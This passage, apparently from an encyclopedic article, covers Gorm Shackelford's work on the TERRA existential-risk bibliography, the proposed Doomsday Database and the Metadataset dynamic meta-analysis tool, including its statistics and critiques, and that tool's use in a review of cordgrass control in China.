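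Other plans seem to have stalled. CSER's *About* page for TERRA still lists Scopus as the only database, with Web of Science to follow, and separate bibliographies for risks such as artificial intelligence as "to be announced". Relying on Scopus is especially limiting for AI, because AI safety researchers often publish first in preprint archives, and a search that covers mainly journal articles may find their work late or not at all.

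Other researchers have made some use of TERRA. According to the note in the anthology, its database contributed to the research for another chapter of the book. Jehn and colleagues counted publications on global catastrophic and existential risk, and found that they grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They checked this count against TERRA's records and reported the same overall trend. That is hard to reconcile with the fall after 2010 that Shackelford and colleagues had noticed, unless later additions to TERRA changed the trend. The check was also not entirely independent, because two of the nine authors, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, had worked on TERRA.

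Jehn and colleagues wanted to see which research communities existed and how they had changed. A bibliography could not show them that, so they built their own collection instead of starting from TERRA's. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for two phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. They sorted these into clusters and voted on which to keep, dropping, for example, those in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. Haselwimmer had recommended much the same approach for TERRA, because rejecting a whole cluster takes far less work than rejecting its papers one at a time. The final review covered 1,105 documents.

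### Whether language models should do the screening

A better algorithm could change the authors' conclusion that the network would become less useful over time. In its guidance on TERRA, CSER mentions some evidence that large language models could improve precision and recall at the same time. But it wants people to assess and introduce these models responsibly, and thinks it "may be too soon" to use them for this purpose.

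That caution is probably out of date as a judgement of what models can do. A current language model can follow written inclusion rules, which TERRA's network never received, and can tell from context that a paper on the survival of human cells is not about extinction. It can also read the whole abstract, whereas TERRA's network read only the first 200 words.

It would be harder to measure how much better the results were. A tester has to compare the model's decisions with human ones, and TERRA's volunteers often disagreed about the papers that mattered. If one volunteer had accepted an irrelevant paper, a model that correctly rejected it would seem to have missed a relevant one. A fair test would need a set of abstracts whose relevance several experienced reviewers had discussed and agreed on.

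CSER's objection to the secrecy of search engines also applies to commercial models. A company may change its model between monthly searches, and another team could then get different results from the same abstracts. Reviewers could reduce this problem by choosing a model that anyone can download and publishing the exact version and instructions they used.

### The Doomsday Database

Screening is only the first stage of a review. Shackelford and colleagues hoped that the people who met through TERRA would build a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk. Decision-makers could use it to compare risks and prioritize the most probable or damaging. They could also plan together for risks that would damage the same system, such as the food supply.

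The authors admitted that it was hard to see how to get from a bibliography to a database of all existential risks. Conservation Evidence's progress towards covering every conservation action encouraged them. They suggested building a database for each narrower topic, such as artificial intelligence, if a single one covering all the risks proved impossible.

The proposal is about how to collect and use evidence. The authors do not argue that AI or any other risk is the greatest, or take a position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

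Conservation Evidence is an imperfect model for such a database. Ecologists can plant cover crops in some plots and not in others, and repeat the trial elsewhere, but nobody can run trials of human extinction. Estimates of its probability come from theory, expert judgement or the record of smaller disasters. Averaging them as Shackelford averaged crop yields would make little sense, especially if several estimates rested on the same assumption. Shackelford and his co-authors partly allowed for this by suggesting that the database could also hold broader kinds of evidence, including material for philosophical arguments.

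Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented debate, with bold claims that often lacked support and speculative calculations of when catastrophe might become unavoidable. A database could store such calculations next to criticisms of them, but that would not make the calculations more reliable.

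The World Academy of Art and Science has charted reports on global risks from 1979 to 2026 and found no consensus on how to assess the risks or which to prioritize.

Researchers often ask experts instead. A study in *One Earth* in November 2026 ranked 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe by expert score. Cremades (2026), one of its authors, lists the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems first, followed by weak state capacity and cascading failures of the food system. Five of the 15 centre on AI and six on climate change. Asking experts is much quicker than extracting data from thousands of publications, and it can identify dangers that researchers have barely studied. But readers who doubt a score cannot trace it to particular studies and recalculate it, as users of the Doomsday Database could.

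## Invasive species, Metadataset and the later record, 2019 to 2026

While the Doomsday Database remained a proposal, Shackelford built a similar, working database for farming and invasive species on his website, Metadataset. Users who doubt an average on the site can read about the experiments behind it, exclude any they consider irrelevant and recalculate it.

### From CSER back to zoology

The affiliations printed on his papers are the best guide to when he moved. The TERRA paper (Shackelford and colleagues, December 2019) still lists CSER as one of his three affiliations. *Dynamic meta-analysis* (Shackelford, Martin and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Metadataset, lists only Zoology and BioRISC. The journal received it in May 2020 and accepted it in February 2021, so he had dropped the CSER affiliation by then. He kept his ties to CSER, whose undated profile describes him as a postdoctoral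 research associate in Zoology working with CSER, Conservation Evidence and BioRISC on how well people can manage invasive species.

BioRISC held its first event, a panel discussion at the Houses of Parliament, on 16 July 2019, according to St Catharine's College's *Biosecurity*. The David and Claudia Harding Foundation funded BioRISC. It produced more than 30 peer-reviewed publications in its first two years, according to the college's *BioRISC policy* (2021).

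An invasive species is usually one that people have brought to a new area, where it spreads and does harm. Invasive species count as a biosecurity problem in Britain because the government's definition of biological security covers the economy and the environment as well as human health. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) cites a forecast that ash dieback, an invasive tree disease, will cost the country £15 billion over a century.

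### Why a global average may not help

A meta-analysis that gives the average effect of a practice across the world can mislead a particular farmer. Shackelford and his co-authors give the example of conservation agriculture, a set of methods that includes disturbing the soil as little as possible. An earlier meta-analysis had found that it helped in hotter, drier climates but not in colder, wetter ones.

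They separate two things that a decision-maker needs to know. "Transferability" is whether the practice would have the same effect in a new place. "Applicability" is whether people there could carry it out, which might be impossible without herbicides or seed drills. Metadataset mainly helps with transferability.

Researchers can publish separate averages for a few subgroups, but not for every combination of country, soil, crop and fertiliser that a reader might care about. Shackelford had run into this limit in his 2019 work on cover crops. His solution was to publish the data with software that lets readers choose the subgroup, an approach he and his co-authors called dynamic meta-analysis.

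Interactive tools already existed in medicine and psychology, and some let users exclude studies or compare subgroups. As far as the authors knew, none let users give a partly relevant study partial weight. They thought ecologists especially needed this, because there may be no studies of a given species or habitat.

Conservation Evidence already let people search for studies from places like their own, but it sorts actions into categories such as "beneficial", which users cannot recalculate. Metadataset stores the studies' measurements, so users can recalculate the results. Shackelford and co-authors did not propose converting all of Conservation Evidence, because conservation studies often measure such different things that an average would mean little.

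Shackelford wrote all the code and released it as open source. One program stores the publications and their data, and another, written in the statistical language R, does the calculations. Users first choose how broadly to define the practice and the outcome. If they combine several outcomes under a heading such as "soil", they must also say which changes they want, since more organic matter is usually good but more nitrate leaching is bad.

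### How the website calculates an answer

Like the cover-crop paper, Metadataset uses the log response ratio, $L$, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the outcome with the practice to the outcome without it.

To weight a result, the program also needs its variance, $v$, and many publications omit the standard deviations or sample sizes in the usual formula. If a publication gives a P-value, the program works backwards from that. A P-value of 0.05 means that one end of the 95% confidence interval just touches zero. The interval is $L \pm Z\sqrt{v}$, where $Z$ is 1.96 for a P-value of 0.05, so

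$$|L| - Z\sqrt{v} = 0, \qquad v = \left(\frac{L}{Z}\right)^2$$

If yields after a cover crop are 0.9 times those on bare ground, with a P-value of 0.05, then $L$ is −0.105 and $v$ is (−0.105/1.96)², or about 0.0029.

Some publications report only whether a result was "significant" or "non-significant". For these, the program assumes P-values of 0.025 and 0.525 respectively, which users can change. With these defaults, the variance of the same 10% loss is 0.0022 if the original researchers called it significant and 0.027 if they called it non-significant, so the label alone gives the significant result about 12 times as much weight.

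Among results that researchers called non-significant, the formula gives the smallest variances to the smallest differences. A 1% loss would have about 110 times the weight of a 10% loss also called non-significant, which pulls the average towards zero. The program's random-effects model reduces this problem by making the weights less unequal. Users can also switch the approximation off and see whether the result changes.

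Once the data are in place, users can narrow them in two ways. In a subgroup analysis, the program discards everything that does not match the chosen filters and averages the rest. In a meta-regression, it fits one model to all the data. With filters for American farms and for brassicas, the plant family that includes mustard and rapeseed, a simplified version would be

$$L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 UB + \text{error}$$

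where $U$ is 1 for an American study and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is 1 for a brassica and 0 otherwise. The prediction for brassicas in America is the sum of the four coefficients. The program tries every combination of these terms and keeps the model with the best AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. If the best model has no $UB$ term, Italian and Spanish brassicas help to determine the American estimate. That makes the estimate more precise, but also more dependent on the assumption that brassicas make the same difference everywhere.

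Users can also give each study a relevance weight from 0 to 1. The full formula is

$$W = C^{1/2} M^{-1} C^{1/2}$$

where $M$ holds the variances and covariances of the results and $C$ holds the relevance weights. If the results are independent, each one's ordinary weight is simply multiplied by its relevance. For instance, three equally precise studies would each supply a third of the average, and halving the relevance of one would cut its share to a fifth. The weights move in steps of 0.1, because finer distinctions would probably be beyond human judgement.

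The authors call this weighting method provisional. A low weight can reduce the influence of a study from the wrong climate, but it cannot correct the result for the difference in climate.

### Brassicas on irrigated farms in California

The paper uses the example of a hypothetical user who wants to know whether brassicas would be good cover crops on irrigated land in California. She has reason to doubt the global average, because brassicas do not add nitrogen to the soil as legumes do, and they release chemicals that can poison other plants. The table shows the steps of her analysis.

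| Analysis | Data | Effect on the following crop's yield | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cover crops | 316 data points from 38 publications | 0% (4% lower to 4% higher) | 0.98 |
| Brassicas on irrigated American farms | 14 data points from 2 publications | 13% lower (30% lower to 9% higher) | 0.24 |
| Meta-regression with the same filters | All the data | 9% lower (12% to 5% lower) | Below 0.0001 |
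| Brassicas on American farms, irrigated or not | 30 data points from 3 publications | Lower | 0.044 |
| The same, with one study at half weight | 30 data points from 3 publications | 17% lower | 0.022 |

She sees a warning that irrigation was not in the best meta-regression model, so she removes the irrigation filter. This adds a third publication, and the fall in yield becomes statistically significant. The three studies are of maize, beans and tomatoes. She is mainly interested in grains and pulses, so she gives the tomato study a relevance weight of 0.5. Finally, she changes the assumptions about missing data, and the result stays significantly negative.

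She concludes that brassicas could reduce yields on her kind of farm, whereas she would have concluded from the global average that cover crops make no difference. The warning is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Her reason for dropping the irrigation filter is also weak, because irrigation could affect yields and still be missing from the best model if the data were too sparse to show it. The paper's summary of the steps still describes the final result as applying to irrigated crops, although she had removed that filter.

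### Choosing the answer first

Shackelford and his co-authors acknowledge that users could keep changing the filters until they get the answer they want. A user who tries many filters will find some "significant" effects by chance (data dredging), and one with a political agenda could run several analyses and report only the convenient one (cherry picking).

Shackelford and his co-authors suggested that users could commit to their filters in advance, or that the software could limit the number of analyses. They left the rules for later work, saying that they wanted to show how people could use dynamic meta-analysis rather than prescribe how they should. Their main reply was that the alternative may be worse, because decision-makers may ignore evidence altogether if it does not seem relevant to their own area. They did not expect farmers or ministers to use the website directly, and thought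 government aides and agricultural researchers were more likely users.

Matthew Grainger makes the statistical objection in more detail in an undated blog post, *Dynamic Meta-analysis: When Transparency Meets Multiplicity*. He has in mind a similar tool that Skinner, Cooke and colleagues (2023) presented in *Dynameta*, but the objection applies equally to Metadataset. If no real effects exist and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in $n$ tests is

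$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

This comes to 64% after 20 filters and over 99% after 100. The problem is real, but the true figures would usually be lower, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and filters often select overlapping sets of studies.

It affects even the paper's example. The imaginary user's subgroup result reached a P-value of 0.044 only after she had changed the filters. The simplest correction for two attempts would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, which her result would not meet. Her meta-regression result would easily remain significant after such a correction, but its P-value is also somewhat too low, because the program used the same data to choose the best-fitting of several models and to test it.

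Grainger would keep these tools, but he recommends that they log every analysis and warn users when a subset has fewer than ten studies. The Californian example would have triggered this warning. He also recommends fitting one model to all the groups at once and pulling the noisy estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Metadataset's meta-regression uses all the data in one model, but it does not pull estimates towards the average.

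His suggestions seem better than a cap on the number of analyses, which users could evade by starting again. A public log would let others see how many analyses a user had run before the one presented, though it would not prevent cherry-picking.

### The campaign against cordgrass in China

Metadataset's most prominent use came after others took over maintaining it. In an early 2023 blog post, *How do you solve a problem like Spartina?*, Sam Reynolds describes the job of maintaining and expanding it at BioRISC, with a focus on invasive species.

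On 16 January 2023 the Chinese government announced that it would remove 90% of the smooth cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, on the country's east coast by 2025. Each coastal province had six weeks to produce a plan. People had brought the American grass to China in 1979 to stabilise mudflats, and it had since spread over native salt marshes. In the Yancheng nature reserve, crane habitat shrank from 52 to 22 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015 as the grass expanded.

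Bo Li, a cordgrass expert at Fudan University, asked the Metadataset team for a summary of the evidence. The data were already on the website, largely because Shengyu Wang, a master's student in Li's laboratory, had been preparing a review. Researchers had screened over 8,000 documents and found 116 relevant studies with more than 3,000 comparisons between treated and untreated plots. The team completed its first analysis in less than an hour.

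That speed depended on years of work, since Wang and others had written the plan for the review in 2021. A province could not have got an answer in six weeks this way about a species nobody had reviewed. This is a good argument for collecting evidence on a whole subject before anyone asks for it, as Conservation Evidence does.

The team compared results from China with worldwide results, and looked at harm to native plants and animals as well as the effect on the cordgrass. A panel of experts then checked the results and added practical advice, because a meta-analysis provides no information about politics and little about feasibility. Li presented a Chinese translation at a meeting that the national forestry administration had called to write technical guidance. It is unclear how far the guidance followed the report.

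Shackelford co-authored the peer-reviewed version, *A global synthesis of the effectiveness and ecological impacts of management interventions* (Wang, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 3,459 observations from 102 studies. Physical methods such as cutting suppressed cordgrass quickly, but the effect faded as the plant grew back. Herbicides suppressed it less at first but more later. Combining methods worked best. Native species diversity overall did not fall significantly, but native plant diversity fell over time after physical control.

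The Chinese target had a deadline less than three years away, so officials might well have preferred the physical methods, which look best early on. An inspection in 2025 could then have recorded a success on land where the grass was about to return.

### What happened to Metadataset

The Spartina review is the last dated use of Metadataset on the public record, although the website may still be running. Reynolds's undated University of Cambridge profile still describes work on dynamic meta-analysis for invasive species. But when Conservation Evidence listed its resources on invasive species in May 2025, it did not include Metadataset. It listed new guidance on restoring salt marshes, with three chapters on controlling smooth cordgrass.

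By then, the same group was also developing a platform for conservationists to record their own attempts to remove invasive species. Taylor (2024), in *Delivering Effective Management for Invasive Alien Species with a Knowledge Sharing Platform*, explains that people often do not report long-term results, and probably under-report failures and expensive projects. Filtering and recalculating published studies in Metadataset cannot solve that problem, because those studies leave out the unreported failures. On the new platform, people would register projects before the outcome is known, return later to add the results, and receive a report they can share.

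By May 2025 the developers had held three workshops and were deciding what information to collect. They needed more money to fill the database and build the interface. The Cambridge Conservation Initiative (CCI), a network of conservation organisations, supports the work. CCI's *Delivering effective management for invasive alien species* names David Aldridge as the leader of a team that includes Reynolds, Sutherland and Alec Christie (a co-author of the Metadataset paper), but not Shackelford.

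### Large group projects

Shackelford also joined several projects that pooled many experts' judgement. Sutherland took part in most of these projects. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, on which Shackelford was the third of more than 40 authors, revisited a list of questions that conservation scientists had chosen a decade earlier.

For the exercise on British biosecurity, a panel of six invited 59 experts, and 41 took part, from universities, government agencies and elsewhere. They consulted another 168 people and proposed 450 research questions. Each question had to have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. After an anonymous vote, 35 of the participants met in Cambridge on 17 July 2019, the day after BioRISC's launch, and cut the list to 80.

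The final questions fall into six groups, including disease, bioengineering, invasive species and the misuse of biological materials. One question is how an engineered organism might enter the country, and another is what rules should apply to species that scientists bring back from extinction. Kemp and colleagues hoped the list would guide research funding. Like any such list, it depends on who was invited, and they acknowledge that some participants might not endorse every question.

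In 2020, Shackelford contributed to a "solution scan", a broad search for possible actions, which listed ways to reduce the spread of the coronavirus without drugs or vaccines. Conservation Evidence uses such scans early in its process, because reviewers need a list of actions before they can look for evidence on each. Such a list can be useful in an emergency, but it does not establish which actions work.

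He was also one of more than 60 co-authors on *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola et al., 2021), a study of conservation research in languages other than English.

### The present post

Shackelford's present post is not known. The last dated evidence of where he worked is the Metadataset paper of February 2021. He was still publishing with his Cambridge colleagues in 2023, when the cordgrass paper came out, but co-authors often change jobs before a paper is published, so he may have left by then. CSER's profile describes him as "now" a researcher in Zoology, but it also says he is developing Metadataset, which suggests that CSER wrote it before Reynolds took over the website.
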